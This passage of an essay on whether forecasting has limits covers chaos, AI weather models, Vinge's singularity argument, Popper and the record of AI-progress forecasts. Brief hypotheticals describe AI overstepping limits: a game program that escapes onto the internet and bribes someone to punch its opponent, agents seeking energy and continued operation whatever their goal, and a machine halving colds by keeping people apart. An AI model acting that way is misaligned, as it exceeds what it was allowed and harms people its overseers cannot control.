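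The anchors are very speculative. Alexander describes some of the figures as guesses from "napkin-math" and says he relied increasingly on AI for the inputs. Samotsvety's score of 50 comes from the team's own account of its record, and one of his reviewers thought 40 was more realistic. A score of 40 would cut Samotsvety's lead over the professionals from 15 points to 5 and lower the second anchor from 65 to 45. The chess anchor depends on the same lead, so it would drop too. There is also no particular reason to expect the next improvement in forecasting to be as large as an earlier one, or forecasting to resemble chess, where both players see the whole position and chance plays no part. Alexander gives only about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond top human forecasters. The anchors are most useful as a reminder that there is a wide range between no improvement and perfect foresight.

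He also suggests that some questions may involve almost no chance. For example, someone who fully understood AI and economics might already know whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. That may be true of the technical part of the question, but the answer also depends on laws, strikes and wars, and small accidents can change how those turn out.

### Why better measurement buys little time

Mathematicians call a system chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow until they dominate. In the simplest case an error grows exponentially. If the initial error is ε, after a time t it has become ε × e^(λt), where λ is the growth rate. The forecast fails once the error reaches the largest size the user can tolerate. Solving for that moment gives the forecast horizon:

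T = (1/λ) × ln(tolerated error / initial error)

The forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement accuracy, so even large improvements in accuracy extend it modestly. Suppose errors double every two days, so that λ is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. Each tenfold improvement in measuring the starting state then adds (ln 10)/0.35, or about 6.6 days, to the horizon. A millionfold improvement, which might be beyond any affordable instrument, adds about 40 days.

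*Limits of the Technological Singularity*, a 2020 conference paper, uses a one-line equation to calculate how much longer a prediction stays usable when the starting value is more accurate. Each second, a value changes to its own square minus 1.9. If the starting value is wrong by a ten-billionth, a prediction stays usable for 49 seconds. Making the starting value a million times more accurate extends this to 74 seconds. Making it accurate to the Planck length, the smallest distance that physics allows anyone to measure, extends it only to about three times the original 49 seconds. For a particular case of three bodies moving under one another's gravity, the same improvement in accuracy keeps predictions usable 5.6 times as long.

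The paper concludes that superintelligent machines might be only marginally better than people at predicting and planning, but this doesn't follow for forecasting as a whole. The equation's exact value soon becomes unpredictable, yet the paper notes that it will certainly stay between −2 and 2. Likewise, we know that January in Chicago will be colder than July, even though nobody can forecast the temperature there on a particular day next January. Many useful questions are about averages, ranges and slow trends, which can stay predictable for much longer than the details. Nobody has measured how fast errors grow in forecasts of elections or wars either, so the formula applies to them only as an analogy. Still, it shows that a forecaster who is a million times better informed can't necessarily predict a million times further ahead.

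### What AI weather models show

Weather is the best place to test these ideas because forecasters understand the physics and can check millions of predictions against what happened. The conventional limit for forecasting the weather on a particular day is about two weeks ahead. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace this limit to a 1966 report that errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. They also cite a 2019 estimate that cutting errors in a forecast's starting conditions to a tenth of today's level would extend useful forecasts in the middle latitudes only to about 15 days. Other estimates they review extend to a little over three weeks.

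In the atmosphere, the limit is stricter than the formula implies. The formula assumes that errors of every size grow at the same rate, in which case better measurement could always extend the forecast horizon. But very small errors affect small, fast motions, such as those inside a cloud, and grow much more quickly there before spreading to whole weather systems. Each improvement in measurement therefore adds less time than the last, and the total gain is limited, which is the butterfly effect in its strict sense. If the first tenfold improvement added four days, the next two and the next one, and the gains kept halving, no number of improvements would add more than eight days.

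Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model trained on past weather. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they compared the forecast with the weather that followed, then worked backwards through the model to find small changes to the starting conditions that would have improved the forecast. Repeated adjustments cut the average error at ten days by 86%. In a smaller set of cases, where they fitted the adjustments to 32 days of weather, the forecasts stayed above the usual threshold for practical usefulness until day 27.5 and still had some skill at day 33.

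Finding the right starting conditions required knowing what the weather turned out to be, so these were not real forecasts. Vonich and Hakim leave open whether anyone could find such conditions in time to use them. When they put the same starting conditions into another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by only 21% at best. They infer that the changes corrected for faults in GraphCast as well as errors in the measurements. GraphCast also works on a coarse grid, so the result applies only to large weather systems. The result is a good reason to doubt that two weeks is an exact limit, but it doesn't show that anyone can forecast a month ahead.

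A more basic problem with using AI models to measure the limit is that they may leave out the process that sets it. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced very small errors into several AI models and into conventional physics-based ones. In the conventional models, the smallest errors grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In the AI models, they grew slowly, at the same rate as larger errors. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that in four recent AI models that produce a range of possible forecasts, errors spread to larger scales as they should, but the models had trouble reproducing the rapid early growth. An AI forecast that stays accurate for a long time is therefore poor evidence that the atmosphere itself is predictable for that long.

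This omission may be part of what makes the models accurate. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained AI on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Models given only the slow variables, at widely spaced moments, forecast them with about a seventh of the error of models given everything. The researchers think the first group learned the typical effect of small, fast motions without having to track them, and so avoided their rapidly growing errors. Versions of Pangu-Weather fit the pattern. The one that moves forward a day at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the one that moves an hour at a time managed 2.0 days and showed something closer to the butterfly effect. Part of that drop may come from the hourly version taking 24 times as many steps, each of which can add error.

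Weather research also shows that estimates of a limit can be badly wrong. Hassanzadeh and colleagues recall one calculation that forecasting the weather from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records. Today's AI models learn from about 40 years of records and beat the best physics-based models on many common measures of accuracy. The old estimate applied to one particular method, and the AI models use a better one. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction could fail in the same way if the best human forecasters share a weakness that they mistake for chance.

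Wherever the limit lies, it is the same for every forecaster with the same information. If a tenfold better measurement extends the horizon by a week, people and machines both gain that week, provided they make full use of the measurement. A better forecaster gets closer to the limit but can't extend it the way new satellites or better statistics can. Better machine forecasting therefore can't by itself make an election or a heatwave harder for people to predict. Forecasting could become impossible only if the world became less predictable, and that could happen only through what the machines do or what people do in response to them.

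## Whether agents smarter than people make the future unpredictable

Vernor Vinge first encountered the problem while writing fiction. The natural sequel to his 1966 story "Bookworm, Run!" was about the first human with amplified intelligence, but he never wrote it. When he tried something similar, the magazine editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that extrapolation fails whenever authors try to imagine a mind greater than their own.

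Vernor Vinge argued in his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity*, also circulated as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, that superhuman intelligence would make the course of history unpredictable. He expected technology to produce such intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and wrote that science-fiction authors already felt "an opaque wall across the future". He distinguished a weakly superhuman mind, which is a human mind running faster, from a strongly superhuman one, which differs from ours in kind. He thought speed alone would not produce the second, just as a thousand years of a dog's thinking would not add up to a human insight. He put his claim about the future more strongly in a 1995 *Wired* interview, kept in Elon University's database of predictions, where he said that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

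Vinge doesn't set the argument out in steps, but it needs three premises:

1. Minds smarter than people will shape the future.
2. Nobody can predict what a mind will do without being at least as smart as that mind.
3. Predicting the future would require predicting what those minds will do.

It follows that people can't predict the future. The third premise usually goes unstated, and it is the weakest.

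Critics have questioned the first premise too. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson gathered comments on Vinge's idea, along with Vinge's replies, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. One commenter, the physicist Michael Nielsen, doubted that very intelligent machines would want to run everything, or be able to. People and bacteria could both be said to dominate the Earth, and neither has displaced the other. Vinge found it plausible that people and superhuman machines could coexist in the same way. Large parts of human life might then stay about as predictable as they are now. But the argument would still matter if smarter minds shaped only some of the things people want to forecast, such as medicine, war and the economy.

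### Predicting the winner without the moves

The second premise is close to the truth for chess. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. Anyone who could always predict its moves could play as well as it did by making the same moves. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they can't have known its moves in advance. They did know that it would try to win, and they had good reason to expect it to beat almost anyone. Yampolskiy (2019) points out in *Unpredictability of AI* that the makers of Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and of the game-playing program AlphaZero were in the same position.

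Researchers use the term Vingean uncertainty for being unable to predict a smarter agent's actions while being fairly confident of the result. In one thought experiment, a spectator watches Deep Blue play chess and gives a probability to each move it could make every turn. If there are 20 legal moves and she has no idea which it will choose, she can give each of them 5% and be perfectly calibrated. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to her probabilities. In any given position, she makes the same forecast for both programs' next moves, but she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

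A spectator can predict who will win a chess game even when she can't predict the moves. Suppose that at ten points in the game she sees two moves that look equally good. One keeps a winning position and the other loses, but she can't tell which is which, so she gives each a 50% chance of being played. Deep Blue picks the right move every time. RandomBlue picks it half the time, so its chance of getting all ten right is 1 in 1,024. Her Brier score for predicting these moves is 0.25 for both programs, the same as someone who knows nothing about chess would get by giving each move 50%. Her score for predicting the winner can be close to 0 for both, because she can expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

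Her forecasts differ because she knows that Deep Blue's choice, unlike RandomBlue's, depends on which move is better, even though she doesn't know which one that is. If she could work out all the consequences herself, she would know which move was better and would stop giving the two programs the same probabilities. Vingean uncertainty therefore exists only for forecasters who can't calculate everything, which includes all real ones. It also changes what she should infer from a surprising move. If Deep Blue plays a move to which she gave 1%, she has probably missed one of the move's strengths and should become more confident that Deep Blue will win, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

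So the third premise fails in chess. The player is so much better than its opponents that the spectator can predict the result without predicting the moves.

### What the impossibility proof rules out

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, turns the reasoning about Deep Blue into a short proof of the second premise. Anyone who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions would be as smart as it is, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. He concludes only that people can't "precisely and consistently" predict which specific actions the system will take, even if they know its final goals.

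"Consistently" is a demanding standard. A spectator who could predict 95% of a program's moves would get every move of a 40-move game right only about 13% of the time. She would fail Yampolskiy's test but still know a great deal about how the program would play. People can also foresee a smarter agent's choices when the problem is simple enough. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of noughts and crosses. People can play that game perfectly, so even a perfect player can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategy. The real world is far more complicated, but it also contains many simple choices.

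The proof is also about people predicting without the help of machines. Someone with an exact copy of Deep Blue could predict each move by running the copy, even if they were bad at chess. Similarly, a machine forecaster might predict a machine that no unaided person could, although an agent that can model its forecaster may act differently as a result. Unaided people might be able to predict a mind that is only faster than theirs if they had enough time, but a forecast that takes a year to work out would not be useful for a decision made in a second.

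Yampolskiy also cites two general limits from computer science. Rice's theorem shows that no single method can determine for every program whether it will behave in some particular way. Stephen Wolfram argued that the only way to find out what some complex programs will do is to run them. Both limits apply to very simple programs as well as highly intelligent ones, so they are no special reason to fear superintelligence. They also don't rule out rougher predictions. Yampolskiy mentions work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some processes that seem impossible to predict step by step become predictable when one ignores the small details.

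The proof therefore doesn't rule out most forecasting. Yampolskiy says that statistical predictions can still do better than chance. He suggests as a rule of thumb that surprise, meaning how much an observation changes a person's beliefs, grows with the gap in intelligence between the agent and the person predicting it. The chess example shows that this can hold only for the moves, because the winner becomes less surprising as the gap between the players widens. Baffling moves also don't prove that an agent is smarter than people. Arbital notes that a program can be less capable than people overall and still surprise them by searching where they would not think to look.

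### When the result is predictable

People could predict Deep Blue's victories because they knew its goal and it was able to achieve that goal against the opponents it faced.

When both conditions hold outside chess, a smarter agent can make forecasting easier. For example, FutureSearch's system gave a 7% chance that the rate of colds will halve by 2040. A forecaster who learned that an AI far better than any medical researcher had taken on this task, with ample money and official support, should raise that figure a good deal. She wouldn't need to know whether the AI would choose a vaccine, a drug or better ventilation.

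But people care about more than whether the system succeeds. A chess player who wins unexpectedly has still won, but a machine could halve the rate of colds by keeping people apart. Yampolskiy points out that there are endless ways to reach any goal, most of which would be unsafe or have bad side effects. Someone who correctly predicts that colds will become rarer may therefore miss the most important change in people's lives. Vinge's pessimism is better founded here than the chess example suggests.

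**Unknown goals.** The forecast gets much weaker when nobody is sure what the agent wants. Suppose a forecaster is 60% confident that a system is pursuing the goal its makers intended, and 95% confident that it will achieve whatever it pursues. Ignoring other ways the goal might come about, she should give the intended result a 57% chance. Making the system more capable could never raise this above 60%. As machines improve, doubt about their goals would make up a growing share of the remaining uncertainty. Yampolskiy adds that even the makers may know the goal only in vague terms, such as making the world better.

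Some behavior of agents smarter than people can still be predicted. Energy, money and continued operation are useful for almost any purpose, so an agent may seek them whatever its final goal. Yampolskiy quotes an example from Arbital in which people find an alien machine full of superconducting cables. They could guess that it was built to move electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. He goes further and claims that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same intermediate goals. That seems too strong, since a system with one small task to finish has little use for more energy. And people who can predict that a machine will seek more electricity still can't tell from that how it will use it.

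**Two engines.** When two chess engines of similar strength play each other, both conditions seem to hold, because each engine wants to win and could beat any human. But each also faces an opponent that can stop it, so knowing their goals no longer identifies the winner. Past results still help. Chess ratings convert a difference in rating, d, into an expected score, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half:

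Expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Under the Elo formula, a chess engine rated 200 points above its opponent should score about 0.76 per game on average, and equally rated engines should each score 0.5. People can use the formula without understanding the moves, and it still works when both engines get smarter. But it needs ratings based on many similar games, and rival superintelligences might meet only once. Vinge imagined two countries racing to build a military superintelligence, each convinced that whoever finished first would win, and each taking greater risks as the race neared its end. A forecaster who knew all this could predict that both countries would act recklessly, but couldn't predict which would win.

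Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who took part in the 1998 discussion, argued that if many independent agents competed, economic reasoning would predict some of their behaviour. In financial markets, for example, when a share is cheaper on one exchange than on another, traders buy it on the first and sell it on the second until the difference almost disappears. Smarter traders would do this faster, so a forecast that the two prices will be close together would become safer. Forecasting the price itself a month ahead would not become easier, because the traders would already have acted on any information that helped.

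All these forecasts assume that the agents follow the rules of the game. Arbital imagines a noughts-and-crosses program that gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. A forecaster who considered only moves on the board would not have foreseen this and would have been certain of a draw.

The laws of physics are harder to escape. Nielsen argued that even if people can't say what superhuman machines will do, they can rule some things out, such as sending signals faster than light or quickly solving certain problems that computer scientists have proved intractable. Vinge, who had once suggested that such machines could achieve any goal people could state and measure, accepted that Nielsen had good examples of clear goals they could not achieve. Relying on today's physics carries some risk. Yampolskiy quotes the objection that people in the tenth century could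 not have foreseen the twentieth, although they belonged to the same species, so we have no guarantee of being the first generation to know the true laws of nature. A larger drawback is that knowing these limits doesn't help with most of the questions people ask, such as which career or pension to choose.

### The 1998 exchange

Bostrom objected mainly that Vinge's idea combined several separate claims: that superintelligence will arrive, that progress will become extremely fast, and that nobody can predict what follows. The third could be false even if the first two are true. He called unpredictability a very strong claim because it means that people cannot obtain knowledge of the world after superintelligence, not just that they have little now. If that were so, he argued, people would have no reason to try to make the transition go well, because they couldn't tell what effect their actions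 would have.

Bostrom's point doesn't prove the claim false, since people may have no way of steering the outcome. But it does show a conflict in Vinge's own essay, which says that people are free to set the initial conditions and compares this to the small events that trigger an avalanche. Vinge admitted that the right nudge might not be obvious. Still, anyone who looks for one must think that some initial conditions are more likely than others to end well, and that is already a forecast about the world after agents smarter than people arrive.

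Bostrom also made predictions, which Yampolskiy quotes at length. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also thought the future might settle into one of a fairly small number of states, depending on the values of the superintelligence's creators. The second prediction makes the large assumption that the superintelligence would end up with those values, which Bostrom in 1998 expected unless somebody made a serious mistake. Neither prediction came with a date or a probability, so they show that people can reason about such a world, but not that their reasoning is accurate.

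Vinge had said that superhuman minds would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand us because they can't think abstractly at all. People can, and they also have language, sciences of the mind, and organisations that understand things no single member does. He saw no reason people couldn't grasp the general nature of a much more capable mind, particularly if somebody explained it to them. He compared the future to a fog of possibilities that gradually thickens with distance, as it always has, rather than to Vinge's wall. One participant on the mailing list added that even insects predict people well enough for their own purposes. Butterflies flee from anything large, which protects them from people with nets, and lice thrive by living with us.

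Hanson's argument shows more convincingly that people could understand a superhuman world than that they could foresee it. Arbital gives the example of showing a drawing of an air conditioner to someone in the eleventh century who wants a cooler house. He would not recognise it as a solution, because he would not know the physics that makes it work. A patient teacher could explain it to him, as Hanson would expect, but he could never have predicted it. He could, however, have made the more general prediction that people, who dislike heat, would probably find some way to keep their houses cool if they became much richer and more skilled.

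Anders Sandberg, another of the thirteen, was more worried about how the claim affected people who believed it. He complained that many discussions ended as soon as someone said that nothing about the world after the singularity was predictable, much as religious people end an argument by appealing to the will of God. Hanson repeated the complaint and asked Vinge to rebuke the admirers who discouraged others from analysing the subject.

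Vinge conceded a good deal to Hanson, saying that he had no "killer argument" against him. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he had found Hanson's view increasingly plausible over the previous five or ten years. He now thought that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no greater than a human intellect. Such a mind would then resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition, whose decisions draw on vast amounts of unconscious work. He was still prepared to defend the claim that progress in a superhuman world would be different in kind from past progress and harder to understand. In response to Sandberg's worry, Vinge said that he enjoyed speculating about superhuman minds, and that doing so would be "a matter of life and death" if the change came slowly.

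In *Singularity*, a later message to the mailing list, Vinge (1998) ranked the ways events might unfold by likelihood. He thought a very rapid takeoff was the most likely. The second most likely was no singularity at all, because people would never learn to manage sufficiently complex software. The ranking suggests that he still saw some point in forecasting. It doesn't quite contradict his original claim, since it covers how superhuman intelligence might arrive and not what would happen afterwards.

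Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, said he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". He thought they really disagreed about timing, since most thoughtful people would accept that another billion years of technology could produce a world we can't imagine, but Vinge expected this within a few years of the first superhuman machines. Hanson read Vinge as saying that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors behind it. He objected that progress had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that the huge increase in computer speeds during the twentieth century had not made progress much faster. This is good evidence against a simple proportional link, but computers might start to matter much more once they can do research themselves.

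The dispute about timing matters more to forecasters than the one about the goldfish comparison. If everything changed ten times as fast, people would know as little about next year as they now know about ten years ahead, even if they understood the machines' goals perfectly well. The uncertainty Hanson describes would be no greater for a given amount of change, but it would come much sooner.

Vinge's critics did not fully answer two points in favour of his strong claim. One concerns an agent's goals, which any forecast of results depends on. Deep Blue was a single program with a fixed aim, but Vinge's 1993 essay describes strongly superhuman minds that can copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit the problem. It might make little sense to ask what such a mind wants, or whether it is still the same mind it was last week. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence would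 keep its most basic goals, but in 1998 neither he nor Vinge had such a machine to examine.

The other is about possibilities that nobody has thought of. *Re: The Singularity*, a mailing-list message from July 1998, says Vinge's real worry is that we can't imagine the possibilities at all, which is worse than not knowing which of them will come true. A forecaster can set aside 30% for "something not on this list", and may even be well calibrated, but a planner can do very little with that number. The man in the eleventh century had the same problem with the air conditioner without any superhuman mind being involved, because he lacked knowledge that other people had yet to discover.

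## Whether the growth of knowledge can be forecast

Karl Popper argued that the course of history is unpredictable because it depends on ideas that nobody has had yet. He had attacked historical prediction in papers from 1944 and 1945, but later decided they showed only that it was a poor method. He gave what he considered a refutation in the preface to his 1957 book *The Poverty of Historicism*.

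### Popper's argument

Masrani, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, a blog post that applies the argument to present-day concerns, quotes it in full. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
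3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper concluded that there can be no science of history that predicts revolutions the way astronomers predict eclipses. He called the belief in such a science "historicism", and Marxism was his main example.

Popper considered the second premise decisive, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". A forecaster who could write out next year's proof of a theorem would already have proved it. He gave a formal version in a later book, *The Open Universe*, and credited the technique to the computing pioneer Alan Turing. The premise applies only to knowledge the forecaster doesn't have. A teacher, for example, can predict quite accurately what her pupils will know by June, because she already knows it.

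The first premise is hard to deny, but "strongly influences" is weaker than "determines". The conclusion therefore holds only for the parts of history that depend on new knowledge. Popper said so himself, accepting that economists, for example, can predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. The first premise is also a general claim about history, and it supports a prediction. If new knowledge will go on shaping events, a plan for 2100 that assumes today's technology will probably go wrong.

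### Forecasting a discovery without making it

A forecaster can estimate how likely someone is to solve a problem without knowing the solution. FutureSearch's explanation of its 7% forecast for halving colds, which Astral Codex Ten printed, contained no design for a vaccine and relied on facts already known in 2026. FutureSearch cited the more than 200 viruses that cause colds, the failure of fifty years of vaccine research, and the need for any treatment to pass large trials and for people to then be willing to use it against a mild illness. Such an estimate is compatible with Popper's second premise, which rules out describing the successful vaccine.

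Mathematics is an even clearer example, because a correct proof is the whole discovery. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Each of these famous problems carries a million-dollar prize. The experts could make this forecast without knowing how the proof would go.

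A probability also claims less than the prophecies Popper attacked, such as that communism is bound to come. Giving communism a 30% chance leaves room for a new idea that prevents it. The physicist David Deutsch, who builds on Popper's work, thinks that this doesn't solve the problem. According to a critic's summary in *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future*, a LessWrong discussion of one of his talks, he argues that probabilities are invalid here because we don't know what outcomes are possible or what options people will have. The critic replies that Deutsch makes predictions of his own, including that technological progress can continue without limit. Deutsch also says that forecasts made without future ideas err in a known direction, and the critic asks how anyone could know the direction if those ideas are unknowable.

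Deutsch's objection is strongest when a forecaster has to list the possible outcomes, as in "what will replace the mobile phone?" It is weaker for a yes-or-no question, where "yes" and "no" cover every outcome, including those nobody has imagined. Researchers can score people's forecasts on such questions to find out whether their probabilities are any good. Poor scores would be evidence about the forecasters, but would not show that forecasting is logically impossible.

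Some outcomes hardly depend on new ideas. Astronomers expect Halley's Comet to return in mid-2061, and no discovery is likely to change when it arrives. Most social outcomes depend partly on new ideas. The number of 40-year-olds in a country in 2050, for example, depends mainly on births that have already happened, but also on migration and medicine.

### Laws, trends and longtermism

Masrani uses Popper's argument to criticize longtermism, the view that improving the very distant future should be a leading moral priority. He thinks longtermists repeat the historicists' mistake of treating trends as laws. Laws hold everywhere and always, so astronomers can use the law of gravity to predict a comet's path decades ahead, but trends stop. A child who grows a foot in each of the first two years will not be fifty feet tall at fifty. Masrani explains the failed predictions of *The Population Bomb*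 the same way. The book predicted famine in the 1970s by assuming that population would keep growing exponentially without technological or social progress to offset it.

One longtermist paper he criticises multiplies the number of centuries humanity might last by the number of lives in each. Its six scenarios range from 10¹⁴ future lives to 10⁴⁵. Even if the largest scenario had only one chance in a billion billion, it would still contribute 10²⁷ expected lives, ten trillion times as many as the smallest would if it were certain. If nobody has a sound basis for choosing between one chance in a billion billion and zero, we can't learn much from the calculation. This is a good objection to such sums whether or not Popper's proof is sound.

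Masrani summarises several replies from Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Daniel thought Popper might be right about some technical sense of "predict" but not about the everyday sense that matters for decisions. Popper's argument implies that social and technological change are unpredictable, yet few people conclude that we should do nothing about them. Daniel also argued that predicting dangerous AI is harder than predicting the climate in 2100, but not a different kind of problem. Masrani answers that it is a different kind of problem, because climate forecasts rest on physical laws while AI forecasts rest only on trends.

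Daniel is right that the two problems are of the same kind. The temperature in 2100 depends on physics and on how much carbon dioxide people emit, which depends on energy technologies that nobody has invented yet. Climate scientists therefore forecast the temperature for a given level of emissions. Masrani partly accepts Daniel's point. Following the statistician Nate Silver, he trusts the simple prediction that more greenhouse gas means more warming, but is much more doubtful about detailed forecasts for eighty or a hundred years ahead. Masrani is still right that AI forecasts have weaker foundations, since nobody knows a law that connects computing power to discoveries as physics connects carbon dioxide to heat.

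He goes too far in calling the prediction that "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" completely nonsensical. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) If the growth of knowledge is unpredictable, nobody can be confident that AGI won't arrive in that time either.

The same uncertainty affects claims about a technological singularity. Popper distinguished technological prediction, which concerns what people could bring about, from prophecy, which concerns what will happen whatever they do. *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places claims about the singularity between the two. People would have to build the machines, but many writers treat their arrival as inevitable.

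### When discovery speeds up

If machines made the discoveries, the main change would be in speed, and Popper's argument would still apply. A machine that could state its own next discovery in full would already have made it. It might sometimes predict what people will learn, as the teacher can with her pupils, but it couldn't fully predict its own discoveries.

Suppose discoveries that could overturn a particular forecast arrive at random, at an average rate of r a year. The chance that none arrives within t years is e^(−rt), which falls to one half when t = (ln 2)/r. If r is 0.05, the forecast has an even chance of lasting about 14 years, or about 1.4 years if such discoveries arrive ten times as often.

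| Upsetting discoveries per year | Chance that the forecast survives one year | Chance that it survives five years | Time until the odds are even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 78% | 14 years |
| 0.1 | 90% | 61% | 7 years |
| 0.5 | 61% | 8% | 1.4 years |
| 5 | less than 1% | almost nil | 7 weeks |

The horizon shrinks in calendar time but never reaches zero, and a forecast can keep some value even after a discovery might have upset it. Suppose a forecaster would be right 90% of the time if no discovery upset her forecast, and 50% of the time if one did. On a yes-or-no question five years ahead, she would be right about 81% of the time at the slow rate and 53% at the fast rate, which is close to guessing. On a question six months ahead, she would still be right about 81% of the time at the fast rate.

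Constant speed is a generous assumption. If the rate starts at 5% a year and doubles every year, the odds are even after about 3.4 years. It is also unclear how much faster discovery would become. Experts disagreed about how much automated AI research would accelerate progress, so METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters (METR, 2025). A forecaster who thinks the original speed and the tenfold speed are equally likely should expect even odds at about 3.6 years, which is much closer to the result for the tenfold speed than for the original.

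On the other hand, discoveries could increase tenfold without upsetting forecasts ten times as often. Even if an AI designed a cold vaccine tomorrow, the trials would take years, and people would still have to get vaccinated. A forecast of the rate of colds has to account for how fast discoveries change people's health, which depends only partly on laboratories.

Faster discovery also makes some forecasts safer. Suppose researchers have a 5% chance each year of solving a problem. A forecast that they will solve it within 14 years has roughly even odds. If they work ten times as fast, the forecast is almost certain to come true. So acceleration mainly makes two kinds of forecast less reliable: that things will stay as they are, and that a particular solution will win. A forecaster who knows that discovery is speeding up can adjust for this, but she has to judge the speed correctly.

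### The record on AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress are a good test of that judgement because they are predictions of how fast a particular body of knowledge will grow, and many can now be checked. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and specialists answered 172 questions on AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to resolve. Four of them concerned tests of AI, and the table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

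| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions from school to postgraduate level) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. A forecast of 2.3% for something that happens gets a Brier score of about 0.95, far worse than the 0.25 baseline.

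The same forecasters expected too much progress on climate technology, so this was not general pessimism about technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been 0.32 million and the experts' 0.60 million. The two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions.

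Earlier forecasts of AI had mixed results. *AI forecasting two years in*, written in 2023, reports that an initial set of forecasts for the MATH and MMLU benchmarks was so low that the results fell at the far upper end of the range the forecasters had considered possible. But a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, cited by Open Philanthropy, found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

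The later misses are more worrying, because by then forecasters knew about the earlier ones. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a test of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted the best AI would score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader noted that the test had only 15 problems at the time and that GPT-5.2 solved five of them. Each problem was therefore worth nearly seven points, which makes the size of the miss less impressive.

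The panel's next big surprise came while one of its surveys was still open. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts of the longest software task the best AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts, from a starting point of 1.5 hours, of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos.

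*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own as a member of the panel. He had predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would reach 32% by the end of 2026, but it was 94% by September. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to be $90 billion by the end of the year, but it had reached $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, although Todd warns that confirming the proof could take several years.

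Other forecasts overestimated the speed of progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, described AI progressing from coding assistants to superintelligence in under three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Todd also notes that most forecasters, himself included, had correctly expected little effect on employment or GDP by now.

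### One error or a misleading method

These misses could all reflect one mistake. Everyone in the 2022 tournament had to guess how quickly language models would improve, and anyone who guessed too low would have been too low on all four tests. If the four results were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts', which would discredit both groups. But if the results depended entirely on one underlying question, the chance could be as high as 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. Events that good forecasters give a 2.3% chance should sometimes happen. The actual dependence is somewhere between these extremes, so the four misses are much weaker evidence against the forecasters than they appear.

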